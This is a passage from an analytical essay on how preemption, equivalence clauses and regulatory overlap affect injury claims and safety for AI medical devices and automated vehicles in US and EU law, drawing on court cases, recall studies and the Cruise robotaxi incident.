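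The majority defended this result partly on policy. Justice Scalia wrote that a jury sees the person whom a device has hurt but not the patients it has helped, so it may punish a design that does more good than harm. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, replied that Congress passed the statute after defective devices injured thousands of people, and gave no sign that it meant to take away their right to sue. She quoted a former FDA chief counsel who had written that even thorough regulation may miss problems that appear only as people use a device. Justice Stevens agreed with Ginsburg about the history but voted with the majority because of the clause's wording. His position seems the most convincing, since "requirement" can naturally include a duty that a court enforces, whatever Congress had in mind in 1976.

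The two cases mean that the more thoroughly the FDA has checked a device, the weaker the patient's right to sue. Riegel's lawsuit would have had a better chance if his catheter had gone through 510(k) review, which averaged 20 hours, instead of premarket approval, which averaged 1,200. This limit on lawsuits covers few devices, however. In 2005 the FDA authorised 3,148 devices through 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 32.

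Parallel claims survive *Riegel*, but they are hard to win. The patient must find a federal requirement that the manufacturer broke, and much of the evidence is in the company's files. State law must also recognise the duty independently, because only the federal government can enforce the device statute.

### An AI device cleared through 510(k)

Suppose the FDA used its 510(k) process to clear the program that marks tooth decay on X-rays. The program misses decay in a child's tooth, the infection spreads and the child needs surgery. The parents sue the developer, arguing that it trained the program on too few children's X-rays. Under *Lohr* the claim should survive, because the FDA found the program equivalent to an earlier one and did not tell the developer what data to use.

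One counterargument for the developer is that 510(k) review has changed since 1982. The FDA now often expects test results for AI that reads medical images, so the process looks more like a safety review than it did for Lohr's pacemaker lead. But the Supreme Court repeated its description of 510(k) in *Riegel*, and lower courts have generally kept to it. Equivalence remains the legal test, however much data the FDA examines.

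The other argument is stronger. Programs like this one must meet "special controls", federal rules for a particular type of device, which can be specific enough to displace state law. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court blocked a claim over the warnings on a box of tampons because the FDA had prescribed what the warnings must cover. If special controls prescribe what a dental program's label must tell dentists, a jury probably can't demand a different label. The claim about training data would survive unless the controls also specified what data the developer had to use.

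The preemption clause covers only devices, so software outside the device definition is easier to sue over, at least in this respect. If the program that suggests how often to move patients is not a device, the FDA doesn't review it, but the clause doesn't protect its maker. When an insulin pump with AI has gone through full premarket approval, the FDA has examined its dosing software closely, and a patient who receives a dangerous dose can sue the maker only on a parallel claim. The clause does not protect a doctor who uses the pump badly.

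### Vehicles

The vehicle safety statute also has a preemption clause, but Congress added a saving clause, under which complying with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". Common law includes most tort law.

Alexis Geier was wearing her seat belt when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree in 1992. She argued that Honda should have fitted the car with an airbag. The federal standard required carmakers to put passive restraints, such as airbags or automatic seat belts, in only 10% of their 1987 cars, and let them choose which kind.

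In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company* (2000), the Supreme Court read the preemption clause as covering only state statutes and regulations, not lawsuits, because of the saving clause. But it also held that the saving clause does not protect a lawsuit that conflicts with the purposes of a federal standard, and by five votes to four it found such a conflict in the airbag claim. The Department of Transportation had deliberately sought a mix of devices, introduced gradually. It feared that requiring airbags in every car would cause a public backlash like the one in the 1970s against cars that would not start until the driver buckled up. It also worried about the cost of airbags and the injuries they could cause, and wanted time for better systems to emerge.

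Geier's claim would probably have gone ahead under the narrower test of conflict that the CJEU used in the SIM card case, because Honda could have obeyed both the federal standard and a state duty to fit airbags.

Thanh Williamson died in 2002 when another vehicle struck her family's 1993 Mazda minivan head on. She was in a rear aisle seat that had only a lap belt, while two family members with lap-and-shoulder belts survived. A later version of the same federal standard let carmakers install either type of belt in that seat, and the California courts dismissed the family's suit because they thought *Geier* protected that choice.

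In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts without dissent. Giving carmakers a choice was an important aim of the airbag rule but not of the belt rule. In 1989 the Department of Transportation thought that lap-and-shoulder belts were safer and that the public would accept them, but it did not require them in the inner seats, mainly because it thought the benefit was too small for the cost. The Court reasoned that many safety standards rest on similar judgments about cost, and that if each one blocked lawsuits, regulators could hardly ever set a standard that was only a minimum.

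An option in a federal standard can be a ceiling or a floor, depending on the regulator's reasons for including it. The outcome is therefore hard to predict from the text of the standard, but lawsuits remain possible when the regulator only decided that something was not worth requiring.

### An automated vehicle

Suppose a robotaxi fails to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle at night and hits her. Most federal vehicle standards concern parts such as brakes, belts and lights. In 2024 the road safety agency added a standard on automatic emergency braking that includes tests with pedestrian dummies, but it barely covers how a self-driving car should handle a whole journey.

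If no standard covers the failure, nothing in federal law conflicts with the pedestrian's claim. A regulator's failure to act doesn't normally block a lawsuit. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed a suit over a boat engine without a propeller guard, although the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided against it. If the braking standard applies, the company would have to show that the standard is more than a minimum. That would be difficult, because a car that brakes for pedestrians more reliably than the tests require does not conflict with any obvious federal purpose.

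The answer could change if the agency wrote rules for automated driving. A standard might let companies detect pedestrians with cameras alone or with cameras and lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. If the agency explained that it wanted several technologies to compete until it knew which was safest, a claim that the robotaxi should have had lidar would resemble Geier's. If it explained only that lidar was too expensive to require, the claim would resemble the Williamsons'. Companies therefore have a reason to lobby over the explanation as well as the rule.

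The preemption clause would also stop a state legislature from requiring lidar in these vehicles, because a federal standard would cover the same aspect of performance. A jury might still be able to hold a company liable for leaving it out. In *Riegel*, Justice Scalia called it perverse to give a single jury more power than a state's lawmakers, but the saving clause has roughly that effect for vehicles.

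### Injury claims in the European Union

People injured by a product can sue under one set of rules in every EU member state. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December", while the old directive covered those sold before that date, so neither would have covered a product first sold that day. Legislators corrected the mistake in May 2026.

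The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires a claimant to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, whether the product can keep learning after sale. The directive and its recitals specify that software is a product and that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination on its own, so a patient who waits longer because the robot's cameras miss darker skin has to rely on other laws.

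Two provisions link these claims directly to safety law:

- Under Article 10(2)(b), a court must presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the kind of damage that the claimant suffered. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.
- Under Article 11(1)(d), the manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect is "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements".

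The defence is narrow, because the law must have caused the defect. Suppose a law requires the robot to stop whenever it loses its wireless link, and a patient is harmed because it stopped in a cold corridor. The maker could plausibly use the defence if the law left it no safer way to comply, but not merely because the robot met every requirement. The defence would have failed for Honda too, because American law allowed it to fit an airbag. Safety law therefore usually sets a minimum standard in EU injury claims. Following harmonised standards probably doesn't support the defence, because manufacturers are free not to follow them.

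Member states may not make the new directive's rules stricter or more lenient, but people can still sue under a contract or for carelessness where national law allows it. The old directive had a similar limit, which prevented France from abolishing the €500 threshold for property damage, but the new directive has no such threshold.

### A missing log after the equivalence clause

A breach of a mandatory requirement can prove that a product is defective, so removing the requirement can weaken an injury claim. The AI Act's equivalence clause could remove the duty in Article 12 to build automatic logging into high-risk AI. The Commission has little basis for limiting that article for medical devices, but if it did, injured people would also lose the chance to prove a defect by showing a breach of the logging duty.

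Suppose a hospital robot, first sold in autumn 2028, sets a patient down on the edge of a bed. With nobody else in the room, the patient slides off and breaks a hip. The patient believes the vision system misjudged the bed's position, and the maker believes the patient moved. A log of what the cameras detected would probably settle the dispute, but the robot doesn't keep one.

If Article 12 still applies, the robot breaches a mandatory requirement. The maker could object that the requirement doesn't protect against broken hips because logs record accidents and don't prevent them, but recital 46 of the directive includes products without legally required logging among the cases for presuming a defect. The maker could then argue that a missing log did not make anyone fall. The directive presumes causation if the damage is typical of the defect, but a broken hip is not typical of a missing log.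 It also presumes causation if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely, which this patient may be unable to do. The better answer is for the court to presume the kind of fault that the log would have revealed, because otherwise presuming a defect from a missing log would almost never help anyone.

If the Commission has stopped the logging duty from applying, the robot's lack of a log is not a breach. The table shows the remaining ways to get a presumption.

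| Ground for presuming a defect | Logging duty applies | Logging duty switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a mandatory safety requirement | Yes | Only if the robot breaches another relevant requirement |
| The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence | Only for evidence it has, which does not include a log | The same |
| Obvious malfunction in normal use | Unlikely, because the cause is in dispute | The same |
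| Proof is excessively difficult and a defect is likely | Possible | Possible |

The missing log can still help the patient on the last ground by showing why proof is so difficult. But the patient must also show that a defect is likely, perhaps with reports that the same model has put other patients down off-centre. A patient without such reports would probably lose. The log matters much less when the malfunction is obvious. If the robot drove a patient into a glass door in front of witnesses, the court would presume a defect with or without Article 12.

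The clause would not give the maker the compliance defence, because it would remove the duty to log without forbidding logs. The Commission could also preserve the patient's position by limiting Article 12 only for devices that device law requires to record the same information. A robot without a log would then breach device law, and the presumption would apply as before. The clause's second condition, that the AI Act's overall level of protection must not fall, is a good reason to do this.

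Other exemptions from the AI Act have the same side effect. If the robot were an unchanged later unit of a model first sold before August 2028, the patient could not rely on Article 12. A hospital that builds its own diagnostic program can count as a manufacturer under the directive even if the program is not classed as high-risk. In that case, its patients could sue but could not point to a breach of the AI Act.

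### Exemptions in state AI laws

American states have also had to decide how their AI laws treat products that federal agencies already regulate. Colorado's broad 2024 law on high-risk AI exempted systems that a federal agency such as the FDA had approved or cleared. It also exempted systems that met federal standards, if those standards were "substantially equivalent" to the state's requirements or stricter.

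In May 2026 Colorado replaced that law with a narrower one, *Senate Bill 26-189*. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, loans or health care. Companies must tell people that they use such a tool, explain unfavorable decisions and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

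The new law treats regulated sectors in different ways:

| Who or what | Treatment | Doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices subject to FDA oversight | The main duties do not apply | Exclusion by scope clause |
| Insurers under Colorado's own rules on algorithms | The law deems them compliant in their insurance business | Equivalence, which legislators decided in advance |
| Lenders that must send notices under federal credit law | One notice is enough if it also meets Colorado's requirements | Cumulative application with shared proof |

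The law treats lenders most carefully, because it removes duplicate paperwork without removing any information the borrower would get. The exemption for devices requires no comparison, and its reach is unclear. The FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules against some software that is still legally a device, and a developer could argue that this software remains "subject to oversight". If a court agreed, neither the FDA nor Colorado would check the software in practice. The law also exempts most Colorado health-care providers from its main duties, except in employment decisions, though they must give patients a general notice that they use such technology.

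None of these exemptions takes away an injury claim. The law creates no new right to sue, and only the state's attorney general can enforce its duties on disclosure and human review. But it leaves product liability and discrimination law unchanged, and complying with it is not a defence under any other law. Holland & Knight also notes that a contract cannot make one company cover another's liability for the other company's own discriminatory use of these tools.

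California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, Senate Bill 53, has a better-designed equivalence clause for reports of serious safety incidents. The state can designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, and a developer may then follow the federal rule instead. A developer that does so and breaks the federal rule also breaks California law, so the state can still penalize it.

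### Would pending federal bills override state law?

Congress could override stronger state AI laws, but the leading bills would not. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, reports this of three major proposals on the most advanced models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that affect other people, so it would add a remedy as well as requirements.

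Attempts to create a ceiling have come from elsewhere. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump later issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Lowenstein Sandler describe the order as one of several pressures on Colorado's law. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, so the department has to persuade judges that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. The three proposals have little time left, because members would have to reintroduce them after the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

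## Does overlapping regulation make products safer?

Preemption and equivalence clauses both remove one of two overlapping rules. How much this reduces safety depends on what the removed rule added. Political scientists have debated this question since the 1960s, but mostly about government agencies, and only a little of the evidence concerns AI products.

### Why two checks can beat one

The political scientist Martin Landau defended redundancy in public administration in his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He began with an emergency landing in which his plane had a rudder fault and the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau credited the reliability of airliners to this kind of redundancy. He argued that an organisation with the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt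 at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reprints that passage. He also saw every policy as an experiment, and thought people learn little from it unless somebody tries an alternative at the same time.

The usual arithmetic for redundancy comes from Jonathan Bendor's book *Parallel Systems*, which Farnam Street quotes. If a car has two independent brake circuits and each fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. Suppose two notified bodies examine every hospital robot and each misses 10% of dangerous faults. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of the faults get past both. If both overlook the same faults, perhaps because they read the same test report, 10% get through, the same as with one body.

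Most real pairs of checks probably fall in between. If each check misses a share *p* of faults and the correlation between their mistakes is *r*, the share that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

| Correlation between mistakes | Faults that both bodies miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 (the same blind spots) | 100 |

A second check also blocks more safe products. If a maker needs approval from two bodies, and each independently rejects 5% of safe robots by mistake, together they will reject nearly 10%.

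Checks are independent when different people look at different evidence, and EU law often provides for neither. The same notified body assesses a medical device under both device law and the AI Act, so the act adds requirements but not a second assessor. Its benefit must therefore come mainly from covering hazards that device law omits, such as biased training data, and Landau's argument has little bearing on that. American law comes closer to his model, since OSHA can inspect a hospital that uses a robot without relying on the FDA's review of the robot.

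### How overlap can backfire

Unlike duplicate brake circuits, agencies can change their behaviour when they know another agency is also checking. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) mathematically models a political leader who chooses how many agencies to give a task, after which each agency chooses its policy or its effort. In the model, a second agency can help the leader when the agencies' aims differ from the leader's. It helps less if even one agency's aims are close to the leader's, and several agencies can then do worse than one because each leaves the work to the others.

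In the robot example, shirking cancels the benefit of a second body if it raises the share of faults each body misses from 10% to about 32%. Two independent bodies that each miss 32% together miss about 10% (0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.10), the same as one careful body working alone. If shirking raises each body's miss rate further, adding the second body makes things worse, but that would take a large drop in care.

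Scott Sagan (2004) raised two further problems in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article on whether more guards make nuclear sites safer. Extra components can introduce a fault that brings down the whole system. A plane with four engines is less likely to lose all its power than one with two, but it is more likely to have an engine fire. Similarly, an extra guard could be an insider who helps the attackers. People may also take more risks because they feel protected. For example, a hospital might leave a robot unsupervised because it has passed two sets of tests.

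Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested these ideas in a computer simulation. As managers hired guards without adding supervisors, security improved at first but fell before reaching its target. Shirking made this worse, but overconfidence did no damage by itself. The result follows from the model's assumptions, so it shows only that the mechanism is possible. Something similar could happen in product law if the EU quickly designates many new AI assessors and national authorities do not hire people to supervise them. Replying to Sagan, Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another's performance and thought the point applied to almost any safety-critical staffing decision.

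Legal scholars have asked the same question about agencies that share a subject. Jacob Gersen argued in 2006 that overlapping powers can lead agencies to compete productively. Jason Marisam concluded that when two agencies are given the same job, the most common result is that one of them abdicates. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) cites both and lists the benefits and costs of overlap. The benefits include better expertise and insurance against one agency's failure. For example, a Coast Guard inspection might find a dangerous drilling rig that the offshore energy regulator had overlooked. The costs include wasted effort, inconsistent rules and a greater risk that agencies drift into doing nothing.

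Freeman and Rossi also dislike the word "redundancy", because it covers quite different arrangements. Two agencies may have the same task, as the Justice Department and the FTC do in competition law. They may have neighbouring tasks, as the FDA and the Department of Agriculture do for different foods. Or several agencies may all have to approve a project, so any one can block it. These differences affect how to read the evidence. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office blamed inconsistent oversight and poor coordination on a fragmented food safety system involving fifteen agencies. But that system mostly divides foods between agencies, so the criticism is better evidence about gaps than about overlap.

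Freeman and Rossi prefer better coordination to merging agencies, partly because Congress rarely agrees to mergers. Agencies that coordinate by sharing test results save money, but they also share any mistake in those results. The sensible compromise is probably to share raw data and let each agency draw its own conclusions.

Overlap can also stop companies from picking the most lenient regulator. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) suggests that Congress should have considered more overlap after the financial crisis because a bank could choose to be regulated only by the weakest supervisor. A manufacturer has a similar choice when it decides whether to describe a patient-lifting robot as a medical device or a handling machine. If both descriptions led to the same AI requirements, it would gain less from choosing one over the other.

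### Recalls of AI medical devices

The best data on AI product failures concern medical devices in the United States. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to its recall database. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls. Manufacturers began 43% of these recalls within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error.

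Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for device specialty, clearance period and company type. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Another explanation is that large companies have more customers, who notice more faults. Recalls happen only when someone finds a problem, so a faulty device can avoid a recall if nobody watches it closely.

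*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 43 of which had recalls. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% where the information was missing. After adjustment for other features, missing information was associated with a 39% higher recall rate, but the 95% interval ran from a rate 16% lower to one about three and a half times as high. This only weakly supports the earlier finding, and the two studies largely cover the same devices because both started from the FDA's list.

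Neither team compared devices under one law with devices under two. Ren and colleagues did collect data that come close to testing whether two systems reveal more problems than one. They searched the FDA's database of device problem reports and manufacturers' European safety notices, which they gathered from regulators' websites in 18 countries.

| Where the device had safety reports | Devices | Recalled in the US |
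|---|---|---|
| Both the US database and European notices | 16 | 8 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| US database only | 36 | 6 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

The US database had reports on 14 of the 43 recalled devices. Adding the European notices raises that to 21, leaving 22 that appear in neither source. If the two sources were independent, about 19 would be expected to appear in neither, so they seem to miss the same devices slightly more often than they would by chance.

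Ren and colleagues do not record which devices were sold in Europe, which weakens this comparison because a device not sold there cannot have a European notice. Manufacturers also issue these notices when they correct a fault, so some may have followed the US recall instead of giving early warning of it. The figures support pooling existing regulators' records, as Ren and colleagues recommend, more than they support adding another law.

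Data on whether devices help or harm patients would be better evidence, but few developers have collected it. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026) searched for registered trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a trial, and only three trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Nine of the 34 reported results for any subgroup, such as women or older people. Developers may have run studies that they never registered, and the lack of a trial doesn't make a device dangerous. Still, researchers would find almost no data on whether children fare worse under one legal regime than another.

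These studies suggest that patients' protection comes from evidence gathered before sale. A second law helps if it makes the manufacturer produce evidence that the first law doesn't require, but a single law with a stricter standard of proof could do the same. The link between validation and recalls is only a correlation, and companies that run clinical studies may be more careful in other ways.

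### What two regulators saw of the Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The next day, Cruise met several authorities, including California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. According to the suspension notice from the California DMV (2023), the video the department saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and Cruise did not mention any further movement. The department learned of the dragging only through "discussion with another government agency", which a spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. The department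 then asked for the full video, received it on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Cruise's account differs somewhat. It published findings by its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings and that the company had meant to disclose it by playing the whole video. According to the blogger Dan Luu's notes on the firm's report, employees told the lawyers that NHTSA received the full video straight after its meeting. They also said that the state's utilities commission, which regulates taxi services, had declined an offer of the video, and that the city's transport, police and fire departments had watched all of it that day.

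This case illustrates Landau's argument. The department had an incomplete record, and it found out because another body had a fuller one. If Cruise had answered to the department alone, the permits might have stayed in force much longer. The two checks were not very independent, since both relied on video from the company, and the department learned of the gap through a conversation, not a legal duty to share evidence. If the employees are right about the utilities commission, it passed up a chance to see the crash for itself, which is consistent with shirking, though the commission may have had other reasons.

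Each body also had a different sanction. The state department took the taxis off the road within 22 days. NHTSA acted almost a year later, when Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully (Chapman, *NHTSA*, 2024). Cruise also had to submit a corrective plan and report to the agency for two years (SFist, *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty*, 2024). The utilities commission fined the company $112,500, and the injured woman reportedly received a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million. If a federal law had displaced state permits for automated vehicles, the state could not have imposed the quickest of these sanctions.

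A single case can't show how often overlap works. People know about the Cruise crash because the agencies compared information, and there would be no case to study if both had accepted a shortened video.

### What a second law costs

The industry group DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of compliance at up to €600,000 for a small firm. This is the top of the range, and the group's members pay these costs. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that bringing a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 into compliance would cost far less, at €6,000 to €7,000 plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Commission wanted the law to pass, so there is reason for some suspicion of its estimate too.

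Much of the gap could come from quality management. The study behind the Commission's estimate, led by the think tank CEPS, put the cost of building a quality management system from nothing at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to run it. A device maker already needs such a system under device law and would mostly have to extend it, so the second law costs it much less than the first. A start-up with no such system would pay the full price, but hardly any of that is a cost of overlap, because it would pay the same under the AI Act alone.

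Nobody seems to have published an independent estimate of the cost of overlap, meaning the cost of complying with two laws minus the cost of complying with only the more demanding one. Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied something similar in Chinese public-private partnerships. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* found that contractors' compliance costs rise with the number of redundant bureaucratic arrangements, but not linearly. An estimate based on one pair of laws may therefore not hold for a product covered by four.

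Compliance costs can affect safety as well as profits, because they can delay better products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hospitals make a million patient transfers a year and that a new robot would cut falls from four to three in every 10,000. Delaying the robot six months for a second assessment would then cause 50 extra falls. If the assessment finds a serious defect in one robot model in five, and each such defect would have caused 500 falls, it prevents an average of 100 falls per model and is worth the delay. If it finds one in twenty, it prevents 25 and does more harm than good. Whether a second assessment improves safety therefore depends on how often it catches defects the first missed, and no one has published that figure for AI products.

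Assessors' time is limited as well. In October 2025 the EU had 51 notified bodies for medical devices. If a file takes 100 hours to assess and the AI requirements add 25, the same staff can assess only four files in the time they once needed for five. Manufacturers then wait longer, or assessors read each file less carefully. The second outcome is worse because nobody outside can see it. Late AI standards add to the workload by sending more manufacturers to these bodies.

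These costs are the main argument for taking machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope and for the proposal to do the same with medical devices. But much of the cost comes from proving the same thing more than once, and legislators can reduce that through shared tests without dropping a requirement. Sharing makes most sense for routine hazards such as electric shock, where the tests are old and well understood and a mistake in a shared test is less likely.

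### What nobody has measured

No study of AI devices has compared the same kind of product under one law and under two. Nor does anyone appear to have compared the legal doctrines directly, for example by checking whether people suffer fewer injuries where all laws apply together than where the more specific law prevails. Freeman and Rossi compare ways for agencies to coordinate, but only through argument and examples. Ting and Ghaffarzadegan compare different numbers of agencies or guards, but only in models.

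Because the AI Act exempts older models, researchers will soon be able to make a rough comparison of incidents per 10,000 uses between exempt medical devices and newer ones that fall under both laws. They would have to allow for the possibility that newer models are better anyway, and for companies' incentive to launch weak products before the deadline. The AI Act also requires reports of discrimination that device law doesn't, so devices under both laws could look worse only because their makers report more. A fairer test would be to run both groups of devices on the same X-rays, including enough from children and members of small ethnic groups to show whose conditions the devices miss.
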